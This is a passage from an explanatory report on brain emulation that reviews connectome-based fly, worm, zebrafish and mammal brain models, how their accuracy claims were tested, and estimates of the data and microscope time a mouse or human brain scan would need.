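Those 162 synapses can come from a handful of neurons, since one neuron often makes many synapses onto another. Wang, Theilman and colleagues (2025), in *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2*, report that most connections in the model have fewer than 100 synapses, so a single spike from one neuron seldom makes the next one fire. Sustained input is more effective. If the sending neurons fire 100 times a second, g averages 0.1375 · n, and about 51 synapses are enough to hold the voltage at the threshold.

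### What the model got right

The motor neuron MN9 lifts the rostrum, the largest segment of the fly's proboscis, when the fly tastes something worth eating. In the model, activating the sugar-sensing neurons made MN9 fire in every run. When Shiu and colleagues randomly shuffled the connection strengths, keeping the same overall distribution, MN9 fired in only 1 of 100 simulations. This control shows that the result depends on the fly's actual wiring and not on a general property of large networks.

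Earlier experiments had identified ten types of neuron that respond to sugar and can trigger the feeding movement. The model correctly predicted that all ten respond and that eight can activate MN9. It did less well at predicting which were necessary. Only three of the five types that flies need for the response cut MN9's firing by more than a fifth when silenced in the model.

The most convincing results are unexpected predictions. Researchers had thought that taste neurons called Ir94e attracted flies to low concentrations of salt. In the model, these neurons suppressed MN9, except when the sugar signal was strong. Shiu and colleagues activated them with light in living flies and found both effects. In a separate circuit, for cleaning the antennae, two groups of touch-sensitive neurons connect directly to the same target, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. Calcium imaging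 confirmed the model's prediction that only the first group would activate the target strongly, a difference that the direct connections alone would not have revealed.

### Where 91 and 95 percent come from

Secondary reports give two accuracy figures for this model. *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (Andregg, 2026) gives "91% behavior accuracy", while launch material reproduced in Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload* gives 95 percent.

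Of 164 predictions, 91 percent agreed with experiments. The predictions were about particular neurons and taste responses, such as whether a cell type responds to water or whether silencing it stops the fly from extending its proboscis. This figure does not measure how closely a simulated fly behaves like a real one.

The 95 percent figure probably comes from the largest group of these predictions. Shiu and colleagues activated 106 cell types one at a time in living flies, checked whether the rostrum moved, and compared the results with the model's predictions.

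| | Rostrum moved | Rostrum did not move |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted movement | 10 | 1 |
| Model predicted no movement | 4 | 91 |

The model was right about 101 of the 106 cell types, or 95 percent. Always predicting "no" would have been right 87 percent of the time, because most cell types don't move the rostrum. The model's results on positive cases are more informative. Of its 11 positive predictions, 10 were correct, and it found 10 of the 14 cell types that move the rostrum. Excluding this screen, the model's accuracy on the remaining predictions was 84 percent.

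Overall accuracy depended little on the adjustable number, falling from 91 percent to 88 when Shiu and colleagues raised the number by 30 percent and to 85 when they lowered it by 30 percent. The assumption that glutamate inhibits neurons mattered more. Glutamate can excite or inhibit in flies, and nobody can yet predict which it does at each connection across the whole brain. When the researchers made it excitatory, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding in the model, and the screen's false alarm rate rose from 1 to 16 percent.

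### What the model leaves out

Neurons in the model are silent until something stimulates them, so inhibiting a silent neuron has no effect. This probably explains why the model failed with a cell type called Phantom, which seems to trigger feeding by inhibiting another inhibitory neuron. The model also failed with Usnea, another cell type. When Shiu and colleagues disabled a gene that Usnea needs to process neuropeptides, the flies behaved as if Usnea had been silenced. Signals outside synapses, which disrupted wiring-based predictions in the worm, therefore seem to matter in flies too.

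The model also omits gap junctions, the shapes of neurons and internal states such as hunger. Its connections never change, so it can't learn. Shiu and colleagues don't trust its absolute firing rates and compare only broad differences between conditions.

The tests also covered little of the brain. Even the strongest sugar stimulus activated 455 of the 127,400 neurons. The model has passed demanding tests of two short reflex circuits, but little is known about how well it represents the rest. Computing power does not limit the model. One simulated second took about five minutes on a single processor thread, and Wang and colleagues later fitted the whole network onto 12 of Intel's brain-inspired Loihi 2 chips, where it ran orders of magnitude faster.

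Lappalainen and colleagues took the wiring of 64 cell types in the fly's visual system and used deep learning to find the missing values that let the network detect motion. The activity of the model's neurons agreed with published measurements across 26 studies, according to the abstract in the We Count research library. Training on a task is a weaker form of copying than measuring every value, but the agreement gives some reason to trust the model, because it was trained to detect motion and not to match those measurements.

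### Eon's fly with a simulated body

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company whose head of engineering is Philip Shiu, released a video of a virtual fly. The fly follows taste cues towards food, stops to clean its antennae when simulated dust builds up on them, then walks on and eats. Michael Andregg, the chief executive, said the company had uploaded a fruit fly and called the result "a real uploaded animal".

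In its technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), Eon Systems describes the work more carefully, as the integration of existing brain and body models.

| Part of the demonstration | Source |
|---|---|
| Brain responses to taste and dust | The 2024 whole-brain model, based on wiring |
| Activity in the visual system | The trained visual model by Lappalainen and colleagues |
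| Link from brain to body | A few descending and motor neurons, with their effects set by hand |
| Leg movements while walking | Slightly modified controllers from NeuroMechFly, trained to imitate real flies |
| Body | NeuroMechFly, an existing model with 87 joints |

Every 15 milliseconds, the program passes information between brain and body. Contact with virtual sugar activates taste neurons, and the brain model calculates the response. Two types of descending neuron control steering, one sets forward speed, and another triggers grooming. Activity in the motor neuron MN9 represents feeding. The controllers convert these signals into joint movements, which change the body's position and therefore what the fly senses next.

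Eon Systems compares this to predicting a car's path from the steering wheel, accelerator and brake without simulating the engine. The comparison is fair, but it shows how much of the fly is missing. A real fly has more than a thousand descending neurons, which activate one another, and a nerve cord that turns their signals into steps. In the demonstration, trained software replaces the cord. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* contrasted Eon's approach with earlier projects that relied on machine learning instead of brain data, but the walking in Eon's video also relied on machine learning.

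The technical account lists other limits. Vision was "somewhat decorative", because activity in the visual neurons barely influenced behaviour. The body could not yet flee from an approaching object. The 15-millisecond step may be too slow for some behaviours, and learning, hormones and internal state are largely absent. Eon Systems warns against treating the results as proof that structure alone can reproduce everything a fly does.

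Shiu and colleagues calculated Andregg's 91 percent figure in 2024 for a brain model without a body, so it doesn't apply to the fly in the video. Eon has published no comparable figure for the embodied model, and it did not publish a scientific paper or the full code. *You wouldn't SIMULATE a fruit fly?*, a hobbyist's blog post, describes a partial reconstruction that took about three days and started from code for the brain alone.

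Accounts differ on how Eon joined the parts. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that the company used deep reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. Eon says that people chose the link between brain and body by hand and that the controllers had learned by imitation. Outsiders cannot check either account without the code. Shiu conceded to The Transmitter that the model is "not a full blown copy of a fly" and said he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model.

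### A worm's wiring in a fly's body

Two weeks after Eon's announcement, a University of Washington group posted an experiment showing that a realistic walk proves little. *The digital sphinx* (Brunton, Abe and colleagues, 2026) connected a model of the worm's nervous system to a simulated fly.

The worm model takes its connection strengths from synapse counts and its signs from neurotransmitters, much as the 2024 fly model does. The fly's body has 42 actuators that move its six legs and 148 sensors that measure the angles of its joints and body and how fast those angles are changing. Brunton and colleagues fed random mixtures of the sensor signals to the worm's 82 sensory neurons, regardless of whether a neuron normally detects touch or smell. They kept the worm's connections fixed and used deep reinforcement learning to train an artificial neural network to turn the activity of the worm's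 motor neurons into forces on the legs. They rewarded the network for matching the recorded joint movements of real walking flies.

The result walked like a fly, with realistic joint angles and coordination between the legs. Worms have no legs, and a fly uses more motor neurons for its legs alone than the worm has neurons in total. Brunton and colleagues conclude that the experiment reveals nothing about either animal. Only the trained decoder learned, and the worm's wiring just supplied it with a rich mixture of changing signals. The researchers expect a randomly connected network to do equally well.

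Earlier work at Janelia supports the same conclusion. *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* describes a simulated fly that walks, flies and steers by sight, controlled by an artificial network trained on the movements of real flies. Training can therefore produce a realistic gait whether the wiring between the inputs and outputs comes from a fly, a worm or no animal at all.

When eLife published the experiment as *The digital sphinx* in August 2026, its editors called the work valuable and the evidence for its basic claim solid. The three reviewers had reservations, which were published with the paper. One wanted Brunton and colleagues to replace the worm's wiring with a random or shuffled network, since they had asserted that this would work but had not tried it. The same reviewer thought the warning should cover any model with many fitted values, not just those trained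 by reinforcement learning.

Two reviewers pointed out that walking is rhythmic and that worm circuits also produce rhythms, so the decoder might be using something biologically real. Behaviours such as navigating by sight might be much harder to produce with a worm's wiring. Brunton and colleagues partly answered this point in their paper by explaining that the worm neurons were active in cycles because the stepping legs sent them cyclic signals. Only the missing control could show whether the wiring helped at all. Its result wouldn't change the main lesson that realistic walking does not require a fly's wiring, since the fly walked with a worm's.

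Brunton and colleagues knew from the start that their model was nonsense. The third reviewer asked whether, if they had used a fly's brain and connected the senses properly, they could have told from the trained model that it meant anything.

Because of the sphinx, the walking in Eon's video no longer counts as evidence for the 2024 brain model. Srinivas Turaga of Janelia told The Transmitter that any random network connected to NeuroMechFly in this way might produce a walking fly. The sphinx does not refute the brain model itself, which involved no trained decoder and failed when its connections were shuffled. The video's remaining evidence is the sequence of decisions to steer, stop, groom and eat, which Eon could test by shuffling the wiring and running the demonstration again.

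### Flies that play video games

The demonstrations that followed the release of the male map had the same weakness to a greater degree. Mineault found that some projects put a very flexible trained program on top of the connectome, and others adjusted the connectome itself by backpropagation. In both cases he considers the connectome "beside the point". Gizmodo's *Google Mapped a Fruit Fly's Brain* (2026) reports that a developer who wanted a fly brain to play Doom mapped its activity to the game's controls and stimulated two dopamine neurons whenever the player took damage. In another project, a Super Mario character linked to the fly brain jumped and repeatedly bumped into walls.

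Mineault enjoyed the public interest and thought some real science might come of it. He also expects the new map to help because it includes the nerve cord, so modellers can now connect a simulated brain to a virtual body through the fly's own wiring instead of a few hand-picked neurons. He thinks making this work is still a research problem.

### Recording and mapping the same fish

Researchers can collect both wiring and activity from the same larval zebrafish, whereas fly modellers have to combine wiring from one animal with activity from others. At about a week old, the larva has some 100,000 neurons in a brain of less than a tenth of a cubic millimetre. It takes in oxygen through its skin, so it can stay awake and unparalysed with its head fixed in gel while a microscope scans its brain. Afterwards, technicians can slice the same brain for electron microscopy.

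Zanichelli and colleagues describe ZAPBench, a recording of a larval zebrafish's brain that covers more than 70,000 neurons at about one frame a second for two hours. The fish saw moving stripes, flashes, drifting dots and other patterns under nine conditions. Electrodes picked up the signals to its tail muscles, and the scene moved in response, as if the fish were swimming. In September 2026 Google released a preliminary version of Fish Fire&Wire, a dataset covering both the activity and structure of one larva's brain. Januszewski and Jain expect a separate map of the molecular types of neurons across a whole larval brain. The zebrafish wiring is still being proofread.

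ZAPBench is also a benchmark: modellers receive a stretch of activity and predict what comes next. The score is the mean absolute error, the average gap between prediction and measurement over N neurons and H future frames:

MAE = (1 / (N · H)) · Σ |predicted activity − measured activity|

An error of zero would mean a perfect prediction. Activity often changes little from one frame to the next, so repeating the last frame could give a fairly low error one step ahead. A model's score is therefore informative only for predictions further ahead, and only when compared with the scores of such simple rules.

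One group of researchers trained a neural network on the video of the brain without first separating it into neurons. They used 70 percent of the recording, from eight of the nine conditions, and kept all of the ninth for testing. The network beat methods that work from individual neurons' traces when given only a short stretch of past activity, but did about as well as them when given a longer one. In the ninth condition, its predictions held up better one step ahead than further into the future. Training it first on recordings from two other fish did not help.

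Like the forecasts of worm activity, these forecasts come from a simulation at best, because the network doesn't include the brain's wiring, a body or senses. Recording one frame a second is also far too slow to test a model of spikes. Some zebrafish motor neurons fire in bursts at 40 to 50 spikes a second, so a single frame can merge dozens of spikes. With voltage-sensitive proteins, researchers can now record 25,000 to 33,000 neurons at more than 200 frames a second, but so far they have published such data from only one fish.

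The better evidence that wiring helps predict activity comes from a fish larva. Vishwanathan and colleagues mapped about 3,000 neurons in its brainstem, including those that hold its eyes steady, and built a very simple model whose connection strengths came from synapse counts. Although the model covers only a few percent of the brain, it correctly predicted how strongly each population of neurons responds to eye position, as measured in 20 other fish.

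Liu and colleagues started from behaviour instead. Fish larvae swim against a current by watching the scenery drift past. The team fitted a network to recordings of the brain circuit involved, gave it a simulated body with seven segments and two cameras for eyes, and then built a robot that held its position in moving water by sight alone. The network simulates this one reflex well, but the team did not intend it as a copy of a brain, since each unit stands for a whole population of neurons.

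### Telling an emulation from an imitation

The field has no agreed standard for success. Zanichelli and colleagues want emulations tested on embodied behaviour and responses to controlled interference, as well as on how well they predict brain activity. Carboncopies, a foundation that supports brain emulation, responded to Eon's announcement by calling for agreed success criteria and measures. Eon says it is drafting its own framework. Three kinds of test would best distinguish a copied brain from a well-trained imitation.

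In the first test, modellers predict activity that they did not use to build the model, preferably in a situation that is new to the model. ZAPBench's ninth condition is an example. The test is much more informative when the wiring comes from the same fish, because modellers can then repeat it with the connections shuffled. If the shuffled model predicts just as well, the real connections contributed nothing. Benjamin Cowley of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory recommends the same control for fly models that combine wiring with deep learning.

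The second test, which the worm models also need, is to silence or activate the same neuron in the model and the animal and compare the results. This test also answers much of the third reviewer's question about the sphinx. A trained decoder can reproduce a normal walk from almost any signals, but it probably won't stumble as a fly does when one particular neuron stops working. The 2024 fly model passed many tests of this kind, so it deserves more confidence than the videos based on it. Nobody has run a comparable set of tests on an embodied fly model.

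Activating specific neurons is currently easier in flies than in zebrafish. Breeders have produced lines of flies in which light activates just one cell type, including lines for 138 types in the feeding region alone. Zebrafish have the best match between activity and wiring, but reliably activating a single neuron in them is still difficult, and experimenters usually stimulate whole regions.

The third test, which the 2008 roadmap set for a copied snail or insect, is whether the copy remembers, without further training, what the original learned before the scan. Zebrafish larvae are suitable because they can learn to avoid places where they received a shock and to ignore a harmless stimulus that keeps recurring. Modellers could receive unlabelled scans of trained and untrained fish and use their models to identify which fish were trained. Doing this better than chance would be strong evidence,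 because a program that had only learned how zebrafish usually behave could not tell the two groups apart.

A model with fixed synapses could in principle pass a test of whether it retains an old memory, since it doesn't have to form a new one. But synapses can change in strength without changing in number, so a model that sets strength by counting synapses would lose any memory stored that way. To keep learning as the animal does, the model also needs the rules by which synapses change. A team led by Columbia University has begun to work out these rules in the elephantnose fish. The team mapped a part of the hindbrain that learns to predict sensory signals and combined the map with other data. Januszewski and Jain call the result the most complete mechanistic model of learning in a vertebrate brain so far, but it covers only one circuit.

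## What the large mammal brain simulation projects achieved

Some researchers began simulating mammal brains before anyone had accurately simulated the brain of a worm or fly. The longest attempt was the Blue Brain Project, which Henry Markram founded in 2005 at EPFL, a university in Lausanne. In 2009 he promised to simulate a human brain within a decade, but he failed to do so. Nobody had mapped the synapses in a piece of mammalian cortex large enough to build a model from, so his team tried to work out the wiring from samples.

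### A patch of rat cortex built from samples

Markram, Muller and colleagues (2015), in *Reconstruction and Simulation of Neocortical Microcircuitry*, modelled 0.29 cubic millimetres of the cortex of a two-week-old rat, from the area that handles touch on the hind limb. The model has about 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses. Its builders combined data from many animals:

1. They recorded from more than 14,000 neurons in slices of rat brain and stained them. In 2,052 cells the stain was good enough for experts to classify the shape, and the team traced 1,009 of these in three dimensions. With the help of published work, they distinguished 55 types of neuron by shape.
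2. They copied the traced cells with small random variations and placed the copies in a virtual block of tissue, at the density estimated for each type in each layer.
3. They found the places where one cell's axon came close to another's dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives most of its input. They kept only enough of these contacts to match the numbers of synapses seen in real tissue.
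4. They gave the model neurons electrical properties that made them fire like recorded cells of the same type.
5. They gave each synapse properties typical of its kind. Experimenters had studied only some kinds of connection, so general rules supplied the rest.
6. They added input fibres from the thalamus, which relays signals from the senses to the cortex.

The model has about 31 neurons for every traced cell. For a few rare types, the team had no tracings and used those of similar cells from neighbouring layers.

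*Impact of higher order network structure on emergent cortical activity* analyses seven versions of the connectome, all generated from the same statistics. Each is a plausible network for this kind of tissue, but none is the wiring of an actual rat. The neuroscientist Yves Frégnac, whose criticism Zanichelli and colleagues report, described the aim as a brain "realistically connected in the statistical sense". This method can't produce an emulation of an individual, because an individual's memories depend on particular connections. It could in principle produce an emulation of a generic member of the species, but only if the wiring rules were right.

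Simulations of the patch reproduced a range of experimental results from brain slices and living animals, although Markram and colleagues had not tuned the model to match them. Changes in physiological conditions, such as the level of calcium around the cells, could also make the network's neurons switch sharply between firing together and firing independently.

The model produced realistic activity from separately measured parts, which was an achievement. But this is weak evidence that the wiring is right, because different combinations of cell and synapse properties can produce similar activity. The patch was also cut off from the rest of the brain. According to *Cortical cell assemblies and their underlying connectivity*, the model's neurons lacked most of their synapses because those come from regions outside the patch.

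### A larger model and the end of Blue Brain

Blue Brain's later model is about 140 times larger. In *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry*, Isbister, Ecker and colleagues (2026) describe 4.2 million neurons joined by 13.2 billion synapses in eight neighbouring parts of the rat's touch cortex. Random noise stands in for input from the rest of the brain. The modellers set ten numbers that control the noise's strength and pattern so that each layer fired at a realistic rate.

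The researchers did not readjust the neurons or synapses at this stage. For example, if they had fitted a synapse's strength to recordings from pairs of cells, they left it alone even when changing it would have made the whole network more realistic. This makes it harder for the model to produce the right activity for the wrong reasons. With one set of values, the model reproduced the results of five published experiments. The researchers had used two of these to calibrate it, so only the other three were independent tests.

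The data came from a mixture of sources, including mice, adult rats and other parts of the touch cortex. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that some of the tests also relied on data that didn't match the brain area being modelled. The modellers compared responses to whisker movements, although the model represents an area that doesn't specialise in whiskers, and they also used experiments on vision.

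Isbister and colleagues then rewired the model's inhibitory neurons according to rules that other researchers found in an electron microscope map of mouse cortex. The inhibitory neurons inhibited one another more and needed more outside input to fire at realistic rates. Responses to stimuli grew stronger in the upper layers and weaker in the deeper ones. The original wiring rules therefore left out details that affect how the network behaves.

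The Blue Brain Project closed at the end of 2024. Its *Next Steps and Mission Accomplished* had set the goal of delivering a reference model of the whole mouse brain, and defined success as overcoming most of the major obstacles to building such models semi-automatically. In its closing statement, the project said it had developed all the main algorithms needed for "biologically faithful digital copies of the brain", including those for simulating a whole mouse brain. But an algorithm can generate a complete set of neurons and connections that aren't faithful to biology, and the tests on patches of cortex don't establish that a whole brain built this way would work like a mouse's.

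In The Innovator's *Interview Of The Week*, Markram said that the Swiss government had provided 330 million francs and about 1,100 scientists had taken part. The Open Brain Institute, a foundation he helped set up, now offers the software to other researchers. Schons credits Blue Brain with useful tools and data but writes that several of its original goals "proved harder to reach than expected".

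### The Human Brain Project changes course

Markram also coordinated the Human Brain Project, which the European Commission selected in January 2013 for a ten-year grant of more than a billion euros. The project's aim was "a computerized simulation of the human brain", according to the World Economic Forum's *Henry Markram*.

In July 2014 more than 150 neuroscientists sent the Commission an open letter, and several hundred more signed it later. They considered the project too narrow and likely to fail. They also objected to its management and to a plan that removed cognitive neuroscience, the study of how brains produce thought and behaviour, from its core research. They asked for an independent review of the science and the management, and threatened to boycott the project if the Commission did not act.

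In March 2015, a mediation committee largely agreed with the critics and found that the project had raised unrealistic expectations. The project replaced its three-person executive committee, which included Markram, with broader leadership. It brought cognitive neuroscience back and focused on building shared tools for brain research instead of a single simulated brain.

The Human Brain Project ended in 2023 without the promised simulation. Technology Networks' *Human Brain Project Reaches a Successful Conclusion* reports more than 3,000 publications and over 160 free digital tools. The main legacy is EBRAINS, an online platform that, according to Healthcare in Europe's *Neuroscience project completes 10-year runtime*, gives researchers access to data, models and software across national borders. These results are useful for neuroscience, but the number of papers and tools doesn't measure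 progress towards an emulation. Because the project largely gave up its original aim after two years, it is weaker evidence against emulation than its reputation suggests, and better evidence that a large grant could not make up for missing data.

### A cubic millimetre of one mouse

In 1979 Francis Crick wrote that it was impossible to obtain the exact wiring diagram of a cubic millimetre of brain tissue and "the way all its neurons are firing". The MICrONS consortium has since collected much of this data from a single mouse. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025) describes the dataset, which covers parts of four visual areas.

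Researchers at Baylor College of Medicine used calcium imaging to record neurons in the mouse while it stood on a treadmill and watched film clips and artificial patterns. They recorded an estimated 75,909 neurons in 14 sessions within a week. The Allen Institute then cut the tissue into about 28,000 sections. People supervised the cutting in shifts, day and night, for 12 days, because losing several sections in a row could have ruined the map. Five electron microscopes took six months to photograph the sections. Software developed at Princeton traced more than 200,000 cells, some of them glia, and found 524 million synapses.

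The map is an incomplete wiring diagram. The software detects about 89 percent of synapses and usually traces dendrites well, but it often splits thin axons into fragments. In the published dataset, people had corrected the axons of only 1,433 neurons, less than 2 percent of the 84,035 that the software and its users had separated from one another. An extensive axon needs between 100 and 1,000 corrections. A full-time proofreader makes 400 to 600 a week, so one such axon takes between a day and about two weeks.

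The recordings have gaps too. They cover only excitatory neurons, and the 75,909 cells were never all recorded at the same time. Researchers also have to match each recorded cell to the right one in the electron microscope images. Experts had matched 15,439 neurons by hand, and automatic methods agreed with them in about 83 percent of cases.

### Which neurons connect

Ding, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*, used the MICrONS data to test an assumption close to the one behind Blue Brain's wiring, that neurons connect wherever their branches happen to meet. If this were the whole explanation, the expected number of synapses N from one neuron to another would be

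N = k · L

Here L is the length of the second neuron's dendrites within 5 micrometres of the first neuron's axon, and k is the same for every pair. In the primary visual cortex, k averages about 1.1 synapses per millimetre, so an axon passes most nearby dendrites without connecting.

Ding and colleagues took 148 neurons with corrected axons and compared the 4,811 neurons they connected to with others they could have connected to but did not. They measured how similarly two neurons responded to the same videos. Pairs with more similar responses had a higher k. They also had a higher L, because axons tended to run near neurons with similar responses. The same was true within visual areas and in the connections between them, in both directions.

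They then separated what a neuron responds to, such as a particular pattern or movement, from where in the visual field it responds. Neurons that responded to overlapping parts of the visual field were more likely to have branches near each other. But once the branches were close, only a preference for the same features made a synapse more likely. Neurons that received input from the same cell also resembled one another more than this pairwise rule predicts.

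This "like-to-like" rule probably helps the cortex process images. Ding and colleagues trained an artificial neural network to classify pictures, and it developed the same tendency. Deleting its like-to-like connections reduced its accuracy more than deleting random connections of the same strength.

The finding means that a model can have the right number of synapses and still connect the wrong neurons. Blue Brain's procedure removed surplus contacts to match the measured densities, but it used no information about what each cell responded to. Modellers could add a like-to-like rule, but it would not recover the wiring of a particular mouse, because the rule is only a tendency. The correlation between how similarly two neurons respond and the size of the synapse joining them was 0.032, so similarity explains about 0.1% of the variation in synapse size.

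### Predicting the visual cortex without copying it

Ding and colleagues compared neurons on far more videos than the mouse had time to watch by using a "digital twin", an artificial network trained to predict each neuron's responses. Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025) explain how they built it in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*. They trained the main part of the network, the "core", on more than 900 minutes of recordings from about 66,000 neurons in eight mice. For each new mouse, they kept the core fixed and trained only the smaller parts that adapt it to that animal's eye movements, behaviour and neurons.

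They scored the model by the correlation between predicted and recorded responses. A real neuron responds slightly differently each time the mouse sees the same video, so even a perfect model could not reach a correlation of 1. The score allows for this:

CC_norm = CC / CC_max

CC is the correlation the model achieves, and CC_max is an estimate of the highest correlation possible. With less than 30 minutes of data from a new mouse, the median score across neurons passed 0.65. Networks trained on that mouse alone needed more than an hour of data. Although the training videos showed only natural scenes, the model also predicted responses to moving dots, flashing spots and other artificial patterns. This is harder than predicting responses to new natural scenes, and many earlier models did it badly.

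Even so, the model is a simulation in Sandberg and Bostrom's sense. Its core uses standard machine-learning layers to turn the video into features, and each neuron's predicted response is a weighted sum of those features. The model's neurons don't affect each other, so deleting one would leave the predictions for the others unchanged. The model would therefore fail the test of silencing the same neuron in both the model and the animal, however well it predicted normal activity.

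The model is still useful to people who want to build emulations. Its description of what a neuron responds to helped predict the cell's type and which other cells it connects to, which is evidence that structure and function are closely related in the cortex. But an emulation of a mouse would have to do the reverse and predict neurons' activity from their wiring.

The Allen Institute built a model of mouse visual cortex with connected neurons. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, this 2020 model has about 52,000 detailed neurons in a column of cortex, surrounded by 179,000 point neurons. Its builders inferred the connections from experiments and adjusted their strengths until the simulated neurons fired like real ones in recordings. Independent experiments confirmed some of the model's predictions about how the circuit is organised.

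A later study compared this model with recordings of how electric current flows in different layers of the cortex. The model did not match the recordings until the researchers changed its connection strengths and added feedback from other areas. Before those changes, its neurons had fired realistically while receiving the wrong pattern of input, a problem critics of Blue Brain's tests had warned about.

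### Whole-cortex and human-scale runs

In November 2025 a Japanese and American team announced a simulation of the whole mouse cortex on Fugaku, one of the world's fastest supercomputers. The University of Electro-Communications' *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025) reports that the simulation has almost 10 million neurons and 26 billion synapses in 86 regions. The simulation uses compartment models of neurons, so it is detailed as well as large. According to Liarokapis's blog post *Simulation of How Brain Works* (2025), each simulated second took about 32 seconds to compute. At that speed, simulating one day of a mouse's life would take about a month.

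The team built the model from the Allen Institute's databases of cell types and of connections between brain regions. These databases show which regions send fibres to which others, but not which neurons connect to each other. Schons notes that the largest rodent sample imaged in enough detail to show synapses is only about one cubic millimetre, so anyone building a larger rodent model has to assume most of its wiring. Tadashi Yamazaki, who led the Japanese side, called the simulation a technical feat but "only the first step". The simulation shows that a supercomputer can run a detailed model of this size, which had been in doubt, but it provides no evidence that the model works like a mouse's cortex.

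Simulated networks the size of a human brain are simpler. Schons reports that researchers ran a basic one on about 14,000 graphics processors, 120 times slower than real time. Communication between the processors, rather than calculation, limited the speed. The group, at Fudan University in Shanghai, simulated up to 86 billion point neurons with 47.8 trillion synapses, or about 560 synapses per neuron, well below the thousands in a real brain. They took the large-scale wiring from magnetic resonance scans, which show bundles of fibres but not individual connections.

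Simulations reached the neuron count of a human brain more than a decade ago. In 2012 IBM reported a simulation of more than 500 billion very simple neurons, several times as many as a person has. It ran about 1,500 times slower than real time, and nobody considered it a human mind. Modellers could reach this size because they can copy a simple neuron as many times as the computer's memory allows.

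### Mammals compared with worms and flies

The 2024 fly model is tiny by these standards, but its builders had a map of real connections to work from.

| Model | Neurons | Type of neuron | Source of the wiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole fly brain, 2024 | 127,400 | Point | Electron microscope map of one fly |
| Blue Brain's first rat patch, 2015 | 31,000 | Compartments | Rules applied to overlapping branches |
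| Allen Institute's mouse column, 2020 | 231,000 | Compartments in the centre, points around it | Inferred from experiments on many animals |
| Blue Brain's larger rat model | 4.2 million | Compartments | Overlapping branches, plus data on links between areas |
| Mouse cortex on Fugaku, 2025 | Almost 10 million | Compartments | Databases of cell types and regional connections |
| Human-scale network | Up to 86 billion | Point | Magnetic resonance scans |

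The fly model has the best evidence that its wiring explains what its neurons do, even though the human-scale network has about 675,000 times as many neurons and the neurons in the Fugaku model are much more realistic. Shiu and colleagues tested the fly model's predictions in living flies and used shuffled connection strengths as a control. Nobody has published an equally demanding set of tests for a large mammal model.

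Part of the reason is that such tests are much harder in mammals. In a worm or fly, an experimenter can silence a cell in the animal and its counterpart in the model, but a neuron in Blue Brain's simulated cortex has no counterpart in any rat. The project's researchers could compare averages, such as the firing rate of a layer, but not individual cells.

The other reason is a shortage of recordings. Schons estimates that the best recordings cover about 80 percent of a larval zebrafish's neurons, 50 percent of a worm's and 2 percent of a mouse's. He also reports that, as of October 2025, nobody had built a rodent model in which a simulated brain controls a physically realistic body. The mammal projects therefore can't yet attempt many of the tests that worm and fly models have failed.

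These projects tried to reach the functional emulation stage on Sandberg and Bostrom's scale without first completing a scan or a database of the brain's parts. Blue Brain's simulated patches of brain tissue produced some typical activity. But its builders had guessed the wiring, which researchers modelling the fly brain can check. When a patch behaved wrongly, Blue Brain's builders couldn't easily tell whether the cause was the neurons, the synapses, the wiring or the noise that replaced the rest of the brain.

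There is still a good case for working on mammals now. Flies and worms have no cortex, and rules learned from them may not apply to one. Researchers needed mouse data to find the like-to-like rule across layers and areas of the visual cortex, and Blue Brain's model let researchers test what a different pattern of inhibition would do. Those who start with small animals will also face Blue Brain's problem when they reach the mouse, but they can test their methods of inference on smaller brains first.

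Larger brain maps would let researchers who model mammal brains replace some of their guesses with measurements. Zanichelli and colleagues describe two American-led projects that each aim to map up to 10 cubic millimetres of mouse brain, which is roughly 2 percent of the whole brain and about ten times the MICrONS volume.

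## Calculations of what a mammal or human emulation would take

A whole mouse brain has about 50 times the volume of either of those 10-cubic-millimetre samples, and a human brain has about 2,400 times the volume of a mouse brain. Nobody has scanned a whole brain of either kind finely enough to show its synapses, so estimates of what an emulation would take scale up measurements from a small piece of tissue.

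### Voxels and bytes

A mouse brain has a volume of about 500 cubic millimetres, and a human brain 1,000 to 1,400 cubic centimetres. With a middle value of 1,200 for the human brain, the ratio of volumes is

1,200,000 mm³ / 500 mm³ = 2,400

The number of neurons rises only about 1,200-fold, from 70 million to 86 billion, because human neurons are less densely packed.

Synapse counts are much less certain. Zanichelli and colleagues give a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion for the human brain. The most precise estimate, 164 trillion give or take 17 percent, covers only the neocortex. Calculations for the whole brain often use 170 trillion, which leaves very few synapses for the cerebellum's 69 billion neurons and the rest of the brain.

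The thinnest axons are about 50 nanometres wide, so researchers usually want voxels (three-dimensional pixels) 10 to 20 nanometres across. If a brain has volume V and each voxel is a cube with side r,

number of voxels = V / r³

At a resolution of 10 nanometres, a scan of a mouse brain contains 5 × 10^17 voxels and a scan of a human brain 1.2 × 10^21. With two bytes per voxel, the mouse scan takes up one exabyte (a billion gigabytes) and the human scan 2,400 exabytes. One passage in the 2025 report gives the mouse only 5 × 10^11 voxels, but this must be a misprint, since the storage figure beside it requires a million times as many.

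Extrapolating from a real scan gives a similar figure. Imaging about one cubic millimetre of human cortex produced 1.4 petabytes of data, which scales up to about 1.6 zettabytes for a whole brain.

Small changes in resolution greatly change the amount of data. Collins, Huffman and Koene (2024), in *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics*, assumed 18-nanometre voxels of one byte each and calculated 86 petabytes for a mouse and 206 exabytes for a human, about a twelfth of the figures above. At the 2023 hard disk price of $11 per terabyte, storing their human scan would cost $2.3 billion. The 10-nanometre version would cost $26 billion. Software can already compress electron microscope images up to 128-fold without making neurons harder to trace, which would reduce that to about $200 million, so the cost of storage would not prevent a human scan.

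### Microscope-years

The time one microscope needs is the number of voxels divided by the number it records per second. The fastest electron microscopes scan with 91 beams at once and can reach 3.6 billion voxels a second in bursts. Over months of continuous work, with time lost to maintenance and changing samples, Zanichelli and colleagues expect 100 to 200 million. At the higher rate, a mouse brain would take

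5 × 10^17 / (2 × 10^8) = 2.5 × 10^9 seconds, or about 80 years

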